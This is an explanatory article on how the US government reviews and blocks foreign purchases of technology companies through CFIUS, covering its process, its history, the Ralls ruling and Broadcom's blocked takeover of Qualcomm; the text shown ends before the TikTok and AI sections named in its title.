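# Foreign investment review and forced divestiture: how governments control who owns technology companies, from Qualcomm and TikTok to frontier AI developers

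## How a government reviews a foreign purchase of a company

In a foreign investment review, a government examines a foreign investor's purchase of a company or a stake in one, usually for risks to national security. The government can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the purchase has already closed, the government can order the new owner to sell, which lawyers call forced divestiture. The United States, China, Britain and many other European countries have such powers, and some of their best-known cases concern technology companies.

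The United States reviews deals through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury chairs. The committee advises the president, who alone can prohibit a deal. CFIUS names semiconductors, artificial intelligence and quantum computing among its sectors of focus. Its annual report to Congress for 2025 describes the review as solely about national security, so a deal's effect on prices or jobs is not by itself a ground for stopping it.

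### Ownership and control

Owning a company and controlling it usually go together, because an ordinary share carries both a claim on the profits and a vote. But a fund may hold a large stake and never influence a decision, and a small investor may have the power by contract to stop the company from dismissing its chief executive.

Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the statute behind CFIUS, is in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code and defines control as the power to determine important matters at a company, directly or indirectly, whether or not the holder uses it. A buyer that wants to escape review therefore has to give up that power, because a promise not to use it isn't enough.

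The committee's regulation, published on the government's eCFR site as *§ 800.208 Control*, gives ten examples of important matters, including selling the main assets, choosing new lines of business, ending significant contracts, setting the rules for secret technical information, and hiring or dismissing staff with access to sensitive technology. Power over these matters can come from a majority of the votes, board seats, a contract, an informal understanding among several investors, or a special share that carries particular rights regardless of its price. The regulation's worked examples show that the percentage an investor holds does little to determine whether it has control.

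| Investor's position | Control? |
|---|---|
| 7% of the voting shares, plus a right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% of the shares, plus vetoes on important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% of the shares, one of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% of the shares, with an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |
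| Five foreign investors with 10% each who vote as a block, beside one American holder with 50% | Yes, jointly |
| The same five investors with no arrangement among them | No |
| A general partner with 2% of a partnership and sole authority over it | Yes |
| Two limited partners with 49% each and no such authority | No |

The 9 percent holder has a say in who runs the company, and the 20 percent holder has signed that kind of say away. Not every veto counts, though. An investor may hold the right to block a sale of substantially all the assets, or to block contracts between the company and its majority owner, without acquiring control. Such rights protect the value of a stake and give no hand in running the business. (Since a reform in 2018, a foreign stake without control can also come under review if the company is sensitive enough.)

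Control also determines who counts as foreign. Under the rule that FindLaw reproduces, a foreign person is a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. A corporation organised in the United States is therefore a foreign person if a foreign company controls it. It is also still a US business, so CFIUS can review it as the buyer in one deal and the target in another. A company that operates entirely abroad is not a foreign person if Americans own and control it through an American parent. A government can control a company by law alone, such as through a statute that lets it appoint the directors. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a deal that doesn't involve a foreign person.

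### What a reviewer fears

CFIUS staff have published a risk matrix for companies planning a deal. It has eight categories, and most of the concerns it lists arise because an owner can lawfully get, from inside the company, much of what a spy would have to steal.

The most familiar risk is technology transfer, in which the buyer takes know-how, possibly with military uses, back to its own country. Two other risks concern personal data and sensitive operational or technical data. A hostile owner could also commit sabotage by disrupting critical infrastructure, letting the quality of a military product decline, or planting a flaw in software that other companies rely on for their security. Another risk is that the owner stops selling to the US government. The last is physical proximity, where the concern is what stands next to a building.

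None of the eight covers the worry that the owner of a media platform could shape what millions of people see. The staff call their list illustrative, so the government can still consider this worry, which became central to the dispute over TikTok.

Before making a decision, CFIUS has to assess three things, which it defines in its risk framework. Threat is the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. Vulnerability is how much the nature of the American business exposes national security to harm. Consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited the vulnerability.

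Suppose a Japanese electronics group wants to buy an American company that designs radar chips. The threat assessment covers the group, such as its ties to the Japanese government and any past business in sanctioned countries. Another buyer for the same company could therefore get a different decision. Vulnerability concerns the chip designer, and it is greater if the chips go into military aircraft and few other suppliers exist. The consequence might be that deliveries stop or that a rival military learns how the radar works.

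The committee must base its analysis on credible evidence, but the framework has no weights for the three elements and no score at which a deal fails. Much therefore depends on the judgment of officials, who work partly from intelligence that the companies may never see.

### One deal from filing to decision

The committee's nine members are the departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and two White House bodies, the Office of the US Trade Representative and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Department of Agriculture joins for deals involving farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the farm industry. The Secretary of Labor and the Director of National Intelligence take part without a vote. The Treasury names one or more lead agencies for each case, and these would probably include Defense in a case involving radar chips.

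Most filings are voluntary, though the law requires one for certain deals, chiefly those involving export-controlled technology or foreign government money. Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them a safe harbor, which means that neither the committee nor the president will reopen the case unless someone misled the government or materially broke an agreement with it. A deal that nobody reported stays open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

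**The declaration.** The Japanese group and its target could start with a declaration, a short form that generally runs to no more than five pages. The committee then has 30 days to assess it. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the companies that it has too little information to reach a conclusion. Practitioners call that last answer a "shoulder shrug", according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's analysis of the official figures. It leaves the companies without a safe harbor, and they must decide whether to file a full notice. Of the 140 declarations in 2025, the committee cleared 92, asked for a notice in 36 cases and could not reach a conclusion in 11. The companies withdrew the remaining one.

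CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* recommends the short form, called a declaration, for deals less likely to raise security questions, and investors seem to choose accordingly. In 2025, Japanese investors filed 18 declarations and 23 notices, while Chinese investors filed 5 declarations and 33 notices.

A radar chip company would probably go straight to filing a full notice. The companies usually send a draft first, and the committee's staff comment on it. A review of up to 45 days begins only when the committee accepts the final version. During the first 30 days, the Director of National Intelligence delivers an analysis of the threat. If no member has an unresolved concern when the review ends, the committee clears the deal.

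**The investigation.** If the first review does not settle the case, an investigation of up to 45 days begins. The committee also investigates if a foreign government controls the buyer, and may do so if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control, unless the Treasury and the lead agency agree that the deal will do no harm. It investigated 114 of the 207 notices it received in 2025. In extraordinary circumstances the chair can add 15 days, which happened eight times. Deadlines also pause when Congress fails to fund the government, as they did from October 1 to November 12, 2025.

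**The mitigation agreement.** If the committee sees a risk it thinks it can manage, it negotiates binding conditions with the companies in return for clearance. For the chip designer, these might keep the design work in the United States, bar the parent's engineers from its network, guarantee deliveries to the Pentagon for some years, and put a government-approved security director on the board. The committee may accept such terms only if it determines that they resolve the concern. It must consider whether they will work and whether officials can verify and enforce them.

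These agreements remain in force after the review ends. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, and its member agencies made 40 site visits that year. A&O Shearman found no penalties for breaches in 2025, compared with three in 2024, of $60 million, $18 million and $8.5 million. In February 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wanted fewer open-ended agreements and more that a company can complete by a set date. The number of agreements the committee ends each year has not yet risen. It ended 23 in 2025 and 25 the year before.

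**Withdrawal.** Companies that run out of time can, with the committee's consent, withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the clock. In 2025 the committee approved 61 withdrawals, and the companies filed again in 51 of those cases. Most had just learned that the committee saw a security risk and wanted more time to consider its terms. The statutory deadlines are therefore less firm for deals that raise security concerns.

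**The president.** If the committee finds no adequate conditions and the companies will not abandon the deal, the committee can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision. A case that goes through every stage takes up to 105 days after the committee accepts the notice, or 120 with the extension, not counting any refiling.

The president can suspend or prohibit the deal only after making two findings, both set out in the U.S. Code:

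- Credible evidence leads the president to believe that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens to impair national security.
- Other laws do not, in the president's judgment, give adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the problem. (This test leaves aside the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute for economic sanctions.)

Neither finding is hard to make. The word "might" covers conduct that may never happen, and the second finding expressly depends on the president's judgment. Courts cannot review either finding, although a company can still challenge the procedure.

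If the president prohibits a purchase before it closes, both companies stay roughly where they were. After closing, the president can direct the Attorney General to seek a court order for divestiture, and the owner then has to find a buyer for a business it may already have merged into its own.

### Influence without a formal block

Presidents rarely prohibit a deal. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 prohibitions, the first in 1990 and nine since 2016, and notes that the government ultimately did not enforce two of the 11. Of the 2,263 notices that companies filed from 2016 to 2025, nine led to a presidential decision.

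In 2025, the committee handled 347 filings. It cleared 67 percent of the deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when the government had no funding. Two notices ended in a presidential prohibition. Companies abandoned seven deals after the committee either found no workable conditions or proposed conditions they would not accept. They abandoned three more for commercial reasons, according to the committee.

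The committee also adopted measures or conditions in connection with 25 notices, about 12 percent of the total. According to CFIUS's breakdown, only 15 of these ended in clearance under a mitigation agreement, though A&O Shearman at one point treats all 25 as clearances that required mitigation. Most of the other 10 involved temporary protections during a review, or terms the committee imposed for winding up a deal that the companies had already dropped.

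For each deal that the president stopped in 2025, the committee cleared seven or eight under an agreement and saw three or four collapse over security. The order of the process explains much of this. By the time a referral is likely, the companies have heard the committee's concerns and know that the next decision belongs to a president whose findings no court will review. The committee must keep a filing confidential, but a presidential decision is public by law, so a buyer can avoid a published order against it by withdrawing in time. Delay also pushes companies to settle or withdraw, because the committee can suspend a pending deal for as long as the review lasts, and the buyer may lose its financing or the seller in the meantime.

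Some of this influence does not appear in the statistics. A seller may turn down a Chinese bidder to avoid the review, or a buyer may give up a board seat before signing.

The committee also looks for deals that the parties did not report, known as non-notified transactions. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Because so few cases led to a request, A&O Shearman suggests that a company contacted about an old deal may sometimes do better to wait for a formal request than to file at once. But a company that waits risks having the president order the deal undone, as he did in July 2025 with an acquisition from 2020.

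## How the US president gained a veto over foreign takeovers, 1975 to 2017

For the committee's first 13 years, the president had no veto over the takeovers it reviewed. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were putting their new wealth into American shares and government bonds and some people suspected political motives. In a paper that March, the White House (1975) argued that existing laws already provided substantial safeguards. According to a Treasury memorandum quoted in *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, a 2020 history by the Congressional Research Service, the committee was meant to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions".

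Ford's executive order of May 7, *Foreign Investment in the United States* (1975), directed the committee to analyse trends, advise on consultations with foreign governments, consider new legislation, and review investments that might have major implications for the national interest. The committee could send recommendations to other White House bodies, but it could not stop a purchase. It met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

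The Department of Defense nevertheless found ways to influence deals. In 1983, a Japanese company tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel. The department classified the steelmaker's metals, which went into military aircraft, and the buyer withdrew. Two years later, another Japanese company completed its purchase of a ball-bearing manufacturer after agreeing to keep production in the United States. This commitment was in effect a mitigation agreement, made years before Congress passed a law on the subject.

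### Fairchild and the Exon-Florio amendment

The veto came out of a fight over Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company whose former employees had founded Intel and Advanced Micro Devices. Fairchild had been the world's top maker of computer chips in 1966 but was in trouble by 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Japanese electronics company Fujitsu wanted to buy 80 percent of Fairchild. Opponents argued that the sale would give Japan vital technology and leave the United States dependent on Japanese chips. But Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services company, so opponents were objecting more to Japanese ownership than to foreign ownership in general.

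The Reagan administration worried that blocking the sale would put off other investors and hurt its efforts to open the Japanese market. Under pressure from Congress, it had the committee review the bid anyway, and the Justice Department said it would examine the antitrust issues. Fujitsu dropped the bid in 1987, blaming the political controversy.

According to *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006), a chapter on the law's origins from the Institute for International Economics, the administration probably would not have blocked the deal. It also lacked a practical way to do so. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would have required the president to declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. One senator compared that to declaring hostilities against the buyer's government, which in this case was an ally. Senator James Exon of Nebraska therefore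 proposed a power to stop takeovers without declaring an emergency, and Representative James Florio of New Jersey introduced a similar bill in the House.

Exon's first version covered much more than national security. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to investigate the effects of a foreign purchase on "essential commerce" and economic welfare, including unemployment and lost government revenue. It also covered joint ventures and licensing agreements. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige accused Exon of "trying to kill a gnat with a blunderbuss". Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker feared it would lead to an approval process for almost any foreign investment. Exon's side answered that the power was discretionary, so an administration that disliked it would not have to use it.

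The opponents won most of this argument. After Treasury Secretary James Baker hinted that the president might veto the whole trade bill containing the proposal, Congress dropped the economic tests and the coverage of joint ventures and licensing. In 1988 it amended the Defense Production Act to give the president a veto over foreign takeovers, based on the two findings still required today.

Congress did not define "national security". When the Treasury wrote the regulations, many companies and lawyers suggested definitions, but the committee rejected them all because they might curtail the president's authority. It also left "credible evidence" undefined. An official told the Institute for International Economics that evidence was credible if it was "worthy of belief". A president could therefore still use the economic arguments that Congress had removed, as long as he could connect an industry's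 condition to defence.

The 1988 law gave the veto to the president and did not mention the committee. In December 1988, Reagan assigned the committee to review and investigate deals, in changes that appear in the National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975). If one member disagreed with a decision not to investigate, the chair had to send the differing views to the president. The Treasury, which has traditionally favoured open investment, therefore could not close a case over the Pentagon's objection.

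President George H. W. Bush first used the veto in 1990, when he ordered the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC) to sell MAMCO Manufacturing, a Seattle company that made metal parts for aircraft. CATIC had already completed the purchase. According to the Congressional Research Service, the concern was that CATIC might use MAMCO to get technology that it would otherwise have needed an export licence to obtain.

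Some members of Congress thought the committee was too timid because it had recommended blocking only one of more than 500 deals. A 1991 bill would have added economic security to the test, but Congress never debated it. No president blocked another deal until 22 years after MAMCO.

### Dubai Ports and the 2007 statute

In 2006 Congress opposed a deal that the committee had cleared after the initial 30-day review, without a full investigation. Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates, was buying the British company P&O, which ran commercial operations at six American ports.

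A 1992 amendment by Senator Robert Byrd required an investigation if a foreign government controlled the buyer and the purchase "could affect" national security. Byrd and other senators argued that the committee had broken the law by not investigating Dubai Ports World's purchase. Deputy Treasury Secretary Robert Kimmitt replied that the committee had discretion. Officials accepted that a foreign government controlled the buyer, but they had already concluded that the deal could not affect security, partly because the company had signed a security agreement.

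The administration had a reasonable argument, because Byrd's amendment did contain the second condition. But on this reading, the committee could use a short review to decide that the law did not require a longer one. This greatly weakened the requirement in the cases where Congress most wanted it.

New Jersey's governor sued to stop the purchase, and members of Congress introduced more than 25 bills on foreign investment. Dubai Ports World decided to sell the American operations, and in December 2006 it announced that a unit of the insurer AIG would buy them. As with Fujitsu, political pressure was enough without an order from the president.

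The House passed its first reform bill by 423 votes to 0. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, in July 2007. The act wrote the committee into statute after 32 years under executive order. It also established the roles of the Director of National Intelligence and the lead agencies.

The act kept the two findings that the president had to make before a veto, but expanded the list of factors to consider from five to eleven. The new factors included critical infrastructure, critical technologies and control by a foreign government. The last was any other factor that the president or the committee considered appropriate.

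After Dubai Ports, Congress also made it harder for the committee to clear a deal quietly. A senior official at each member agency had to certify to Congress that no security concern remained unresolved. After an investigation, the head of the department or the deputy had to certify this, and could expect to be held accountable for approving an unpopular purchase. Lawmakers could also ask for confidential briefings on cleared deals.

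While Congress was still debating reform, the Bush administration made its approvals less final. In late 2006, it approved the French company Alcatel's purchase of Lucent, the owner of Bell Labs, on the condition that it could reopen the case if the companies materially breached their security agreement. Business groups objected because companies had voluntarily submitted deals for review on the understanding that approval was final.

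### What a court can review

For more than two decades after 1988, no federal court considered how far the statute's bar on judicial review limited the constitutional right to due process, which generally entitles people to a fair procedure before the government takes their property. The first court to consider the question did so in a case about wind farms (Wakeman 2014, *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*).

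Ralls Corporation was a Delaware company owned by two Chinese nationals, both executives at the Chinese manufacturer Sany. It looked for American sites where it could demonstrate Sany's wind turbines. In March 2012 it bought four companies that held the land rights, permits and power contracts for wind farms in north-central Oregon. Three of the sites lay within seven miles of restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing practice, and the fourth lay inside it. Ralls moved the fourth site at the Navy's request, but the new location was still inside the restricted airspace.

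Ralls had not reported the purchase. It filed a notice in June, after the committee warned that the Defense Department would otherwise file one. Within a month the committee ordered it to stop building and stay off the sites. On September 28, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell all four companies within 90 days and to remove everything it had installed. Ralls had answered questions and given officials a presentation, but nobody had told it what the threat was or shown it any evidence. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

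Ralls sued and lost in the district court, which held that Ralls had bought the companies knowing a president might veto the purchase and had passed up the chance to ask for clearance first. In July 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington reversed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote the three-judge panel's opinion in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014).

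The government mainly argued that the bar on judicial review covered everything the president did under the statute, including the decision to withhold information from Ralls. Henderson read the bar more narrowly, as protecting only the final action against a deal. Its text did not mention constitutional challenges to the procedure before that action. Earlier cases required clear and convincing evidence that Congress meant to shut out constitutional claims, and the court found none.

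The government also argued that the dispute was a political question that judges should leave alone. The court agreed that it could not second-guess the president about a threat to national security. But Ralls was arguing that it should have been able to see the evidence and reply before the president decided, and judges routinely rule on whether a procedure is fair.

Henderson next reasoned that Ralls's property rights under Oregon law became complete when the purchase closed, and that the government could not weaken them by announcing beforehand that it might take them away. Ralls had not given up those rights by closing before it filed, because the regulations let companies file either before or after a deal. This reasoning fits completed purchases best, since a bidder that has not yet closed has less property to lose. The opinion does not settle how much protection such a bidder would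 get.

To decide what procedure Ralls was owed, the court turned to cases about foreign groups the State Department had designated as terrorist organisations. Even those groups had a right to see the unclassified evidence before the government cut off their bank accounts. Ralls had property worth about $6 million at stake and had received less process. The court held that a company must receive notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and an opportunity to rebut it. The committee can provide all of this on the president's behalf.

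The ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back. The president does not have to disclose classified evidence or explain his thinking on sensitive questions, and the court said it was unsure whether a better procedure would have changed the outcome. The government had relied on both classified and unclassified material, so a company in Ralls's position might be able to answer only the unclassified part of the case. The appeals court sent the dispute back to the district court, and Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

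The committee responded to the ruling by sending companies what lawyers call due process letters, which set out its concerns and, where possible, the unclassified information behind them. According to *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, no court tested these letters until 2026, when the Justice Department sued the Chinese company Suirui for failing to sell Jupiter Systems, the American business at issue in the July 2025 order. Suirui argued that the committee had sent it only a summary and owed it the underlying unclassified record.

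In May 2026 a district court rejected that argument at a preliminary stage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) reports that the judge found the committee's letters had disclosed its concerns and its unclassified evidence, and that the companies had been able to respond. The judge did let Suirui raise the constitutional defence, which the government had tried to keep out of that court. Suirui appealed. So far, *Ralls* seems to require officials to set out their concerns and unclassified evidence in a letter, but it has not saved a purchase. Another law firm's review, Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), advises companies to assume that their practical remedy is to negotiate with the committee.

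### Aixtron and Lattice

The next two prohibitions after Ralls both concerned semiconductors, and both buyers had Chinese state funding. One target was Aixtron, a German maker of chip-manufacturing equipment with a business in California. The bidder, Grand Chip, was also registered in Germany but was backed by Chinese investors. The Congressional Research Service lists the bid under the name of the China IC Fund, a government-backed fund for building up China's chip industry.

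In December 2016 Obama prohibited Grand Chip, a Chinese-backed buyer, from purchasing the American business of Aixtron, a German company. The Treasury said the risk lay in the military uses of Aixtron's accumulated knowledge and experience, to which its American staff contributed. The president had no authority over the rest of Aixtron, but his order led Grand Chip to drop its whole offer within days.

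In September 2017, President Donald Trump prohibited the sale of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company that made programmable chips, which customers can configure after buying them. The buyer would have been Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a private equity firm with an office in California and money from a fund owned by Chinese government entities. This time, besides the transfer of know-how, the Treasury cited the Chinese government's support for the purchase, the US government's own use of Lattice products, and its need for a chip supply it could trust. A promise to keep Lattice's designs in Oregon would not have resolved the supply concern, because the new owner would still have controlled a supplier to the government.

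## Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, 2017 to 2018

On March 12, 2018, six months after the Lattice order, Trump prohibited a much larger semiconductor deal, Broadcom's proposed takeover of Qualcomm, by then worth about $117 billion. Broadcom was a chipmaker with its legal home in Singapore, and Qualcomm, based in San Diego, was the world's largest maker of mobile phone chips. Qualcomm's board had never agreed to the takeover, and the shareholders had not yet voted. The order was the fifth prohibition since 1988 and the first against a buyer that was not Chinese.

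Broadcom was foreign mainly because it was based in Singapore. According to Freshfields' *President Trump blocks Broadcom takeover of Qualcomm despite re-domiciliation efforts* (2018), the original Broadcom was American and moved its headquarters to Singapore when it merged with Avago Technologies, in a deal CFIUS approved. Its shares still traded on NASDAQ, and its largest shareholders were American institutions such as BlackRock and Vanguard. Fox Business' *Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm confirmed as a security risk* attributes the move to taxes.

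On November 2, 2017, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, announced at the White House that the company would move its legal home back to the United States. Tan credited the Republican tax plan, but the move also addressed CFIUS's opposition to Broadcom's $5.5 billion purchase of Brocade, an American networking company. Broadcom completed that deal only after promising to move.

### Three offers and a contest for the board

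Four days after the White House announcement, Broadcom (2017) offered $70 for each Qualcomm share, $60 in cash and $10 in Broadcom stock. The offer was 28 percent above Qualcomm's share price before reports of a bid. Broadcom valued the deal at $130 billion, including $25 billion of debt and Qualcomm's pending purchase of NXP Semiconductors. Qualcomm's board unanimously rejected the offer as far too low.

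A bidder in this position can appeal to the shareholders, who elect the board. In December, Broadcom nominated 11 people to replace all of Qualcomm's directors. Qualcomm rejected them on December 22. This led to a proxy contest, as Reuters' *Qualcomm and Broadcom Are Poised for a Bitter Battle in 2018* (2017) predicted. In such a contest, each side asks shareholders to authorise it to cast their votes. The vote was due at Qualcomm's annual meeting on March 6, 2018.

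On February 5, Broadcom (2018) raised its offer to $82 a share, again with $60 in cash, and called this its best and final price. The offer required Qualcomm not to delay its annual meeting past March 6. Broadcom said it would drop the bid after the meeting unless it had a signed agreement or its nominees had won. These terms gave Qualcomm's directors a strong reason to want a postponement, which would breach the offer's conditions.

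Broadcom also promised to pay Qualcomm $8 billion if regulators stopped the deal. Qualcomm's board rejected the new offer anyway, partly because it considered the commitments on regulatory approval too weak.

By late February, Broadcom had cut its slate from 11 nominees to six, still enough for a majority. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended four of them. Qualcomm then raised its bid for NXP from $110 to $127.50 a share. On February 21, Broadcom lowered its offer for Qualcomm from $82 to $79 a share, complaining that Qualcomm had transferred $6.2 billion from its own shareholders to NXP's. Broadcom said it would return to $82 if the NXP purchase fell through.

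Broadcom seemed likely to win the vote. BloombergQuint's *Qualcomm Faces Old Crises Shadowed by Broadcom What-Ifs* later reported that the company had appeared ready to take control of Qualcomm's board before the president stepped in.

### Qualcomm's own filing

On January 29, Qualcomm had filed a notice with CFIUS on its own, asking the committee to review Broadcom's campaign for shareholders' votes. Buyer and target normally file together after signing an agreement. According to *Why CFIUS Intervened In Broadcom*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, it is highly unusual for one party to file without the other's knowledge. Qualcomm had warned its shareholders in January that the bid carried national security risks, but had not told them about the filing.

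Members of Congress also pressed for a review. Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the pending bill to reform CFIUS, wrote to Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin on February 26, and Representative Mike Gallagher and others wrote on March 1. Both letters raised 5G, the generation of mobile networks then in development.

On Sunday, March 4, two days before the vote, the Treasury filed a notice of its own that widened the review from the vote campaign to the whole takeover. CFIUS issued an interim order the same day, which appears in Qualcomm's *Form 8-K* (2018), a filing with the securities regulator. The committee imposed three main requirements:

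- Qualcomm had to postpone its annual meeting by 30 days and could not count any votes for directors.
- Qualcomm could not accept a merger agreement with Broadcom, or take any step towards accepting one.
- Broadcom had to give the committee five business days' notice before taking any action to move its legal home to the United States.

The next day the committee changed the first requirement slightly, so that Qualcomm opened the meeting on March 6 and adjourned it at once.

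It was doubtful whether CFIUS could do this, because its power covers transactions and the two companies had not agreed on one. Kirkland's *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom/Qualcomm Fight* (March 2018) found a plausible argument that the committee had exceeded its authority. In the interim order, the committee justified its action by treating the vote and the merger as parts of one plan. Broadcom was collecting proxies to elect a majority of Qualcomm's board, which would then approve a merger agreement that Broadcom had already drafted and made public.

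This reading is reasonable because control can come through board seats as well as shares, but it assumes that the nominees would do what Broadcom wanted. Broadcom called them independent, while its critics pointed to reports that it had paid each of them $100,000.

On March 5, Broadcom accused Qualcomm of filing "secretly" in a "blatant, desperate act" to protect its directors. Qualcomm (2018) replied that the inquiry could not have surprised Broadcom, which had been dealing with CFIUS for weeks and had made two written submissions. The Treasury's letters confirm the submissions, dated February 21 and March 2. Both accounts can be true, because Broadcom knew that the committee was asking questions but says it learned only on the night of March 4 that Qualcomm had started the process.

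The filing worked as a takeover defence for Qualcomm's directors. It required little of them, and it moved the decision from shareholders who seemed ready to vote them out to officials worried about China. The directors may also have believed the bid was dangerous, but outsiders can't easily judge this because the same filing kept them in their jobs.

### Research cuts as a security risk

In a March 5 letter to both companies' lawyers, the Treasury Department (2018) expressed concern that Broadcom would run Qualcomm for short-term profit and spend too little on research. In the earlier cases, officials had mostly feared that an owner would pass on technology or use its access against the United States.

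Broadcom had arranged $106 billion of debt, which would have been the largest corporate acquisition loan on record. The Treasury thought repaying it could push Broadcom to cut long-term investment. Broadcom might also change how Qualcomm licensed its patents, and the income from those licences paid for much of Qualcomm's research.

With less research, Qualcomm would lose influence over 5G standards, the technical rules that let phones and network equipment from different manufacturers work together. Companies propose their own inventions for these standards. If the industry adopts one, every manufacturer that follows the standard needs a licence to the patent behind it, known as an essential patent. Qualcomm had led the work on 3G and 4G and was ahead on 5G. Huawei, the Chinese network equipment maker, held about 10 percent of the essential 5G patents and was spending more on research. The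 Treasury expected Chinese companies to compete hard for any influence Qualcomm lost, and concluded that Chinese dominance in 5G would seriously damage American security.

The department also had a more conventional worry. Qualcomm was the only supplier under classified contracts with the Department of Defense, and the government wanted to be sure it could keep getting the company's products. But the letter offers no evidence that Broadcom meant to stop supplying them.

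Much of the case was classified. The Treasury said only that the case also involved Broadcom's relationships with "third party foreign entities". Kirkland thought this probably meant agreements to develop technology with Chinese companies, apparently unrelated to the bid. Hughes Hubbard's *Broadcom-Qualcomm Blocked Deal Shows Expanding CFIUS Reach in High-Tech Sector* mentions speculation that the phrase referred to Huawei. If the secret evidence was strong, the research argument may have mattered less to the decision than the published letter suggests.

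The public evidence that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending was thin. In its letter, the Treasury wrote that Broadcom's earlier acquisitions had led to cuts in research spending, but it gave no figures for any of the companies Broadcom had bought. It cited press reports that Broadcom had spent six times as much on acquisitions as on research over about 12 years, but a company that buys many others can have a high ratio even if it increases its research budget every year. The Treasury also relied on complaints from former employees.

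The Treasury had firmer evidence on licensing. Qualcomm believed that Broadcom would change Qualcomm's licensing model, and Tan had called the model "broken" and said he would reset it. But he had not explained what would replace it, so the effect on Qualcomm's research budget was still uncertain.

The later steps are also uncertain. Even if Qualcomm fell behind, a company other than Huawei might benefit. The Federalist Society article *President Trump and CFIUS Were Right to Halt Broadcom's Hostile Takeover Attempt* names both Huawei and Nokia as companies that might come to dominate 5G. Nokia is Finnish, and a stronger Nokia would have been a much smaller problem for Washington.

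In the March 5 letter, the Treasury described these as potential concerns and said CFIUS would assess how likely they were. In a second letter six days later, it wrote that the investigation had so far confirmed them, but gave no new unclassified evidence.

In a letter to Congress on March 9, Broadcom called the idea that it would slash 5G funding "completely unfounded". Tan wrote that Broadcom had a record of investing in the core businesses of the companies it bought, and that at Qualcomm this meant 5G. Broadcom promised not to sell critical national security assets to foreign companies and pledged a $1.5 billion fund to train American radio engineers.

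Tan said the licence income that the Treasury wanted to protect came from "predatory and anticompetitive practices" that had brought Qualcomm into conflict with customers and antitrust regulators around the world. He added that other leading technology companies paid for their research without breaking the law.

The weak point in this reply was that Tan never said how much Broadcom would spend on Qualcomm's research. A company can protect its core products and still cut the speculative work that leads to the next standard. The training fund did not address this, and a letter to Congress was not binding. CFIUS could in principle have asked for a mitigation agreement with a minimum research budget, since it had accepted promises about production in other cases. Neither of the Treasury's published letters mentions an attempt to negotiate one. Such an agreement would have been awkward to enforce,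 because officials can check a budget more easily than the quality of the research.

The most serious objection came from Freshfields, which argued that the feared harm had nothing to do with foreign ownership. An American private equity firm could load Qualcomm with the same debt and change the same licences, and CFIUS would have no power to object. Freshfields also pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the bid. The FTC routinely considers whether mergers will reduce innovation, and has more expertise in the question than CFIUS.

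The Treasury still had some legal support. The power can be used only when the owner is foreign, but the law does not say that the danger must come from the owner's nationality. The Congressional Research Service lists American technological leadership in areas affecting national security among the factors that the committee considers. An antitrust agency examines a merger's effect on competition and would not normally consider whether the merger helps Huawei.

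Freshfields' objection is stronger as a point about policy. If cuts to Qualcomm's research would endanger the country, a rule that applies only to foreign buyers gives poor protection. It also gives officials a reason to judge a foreign company's plans on matters such as debt and pricing, which they would leave to shareholders if the buyer were American. By connecting research spending to defence, the Treasury brought back the kind of economic argument that Congress had removed from the test in 1988.

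Nobody can check the prediction, because Broadcom never gained control of Qualcomm. But Qualcomm's managers were also under pressure to raise short-term profits, and had promised to cut costs by $1 billion to persuade investors that they were better off without Broadcom.

### The race to change domicile

While officials were studying the bid, Broadcom was planning to become an American company by May 6, 2018, a move that would take it out of their jurisdiction. It expected the takeover of Qualcomm to close about a year after signing, by which time the buyer would have been American. On March 5, Broadcom said publicly that CFIUS could not review the deal once the move was complete.

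Lawyers were less sure. CFIUS looks at who controls a company as well as where it is registered, and Kirkland wrote that the effect of an American domicile was not entirely clear. The Federalist Society's article argued that a move would not necessarily end a review already under way, and asked whether NORINCO, a Chinese arms manufacturer, could buy the American missile maker Raytheon just by registering in the United States first.

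The comparison is weak. NORINCO would still be a foreign person after the move because the Chinese state would still control it. Broadcom had no known foreign owner of this kind. By its own account, 90 percent of its shareholders were in the United States, and nearly all its directors were American citizens. The article mentions that Silver Lake, the American private equity firm backing the bid, often worked with Chinese money, but it offers no evidence that any went into this deal. On the public record, Broadcom would probably have had the better argument after moving, at least against a new review.

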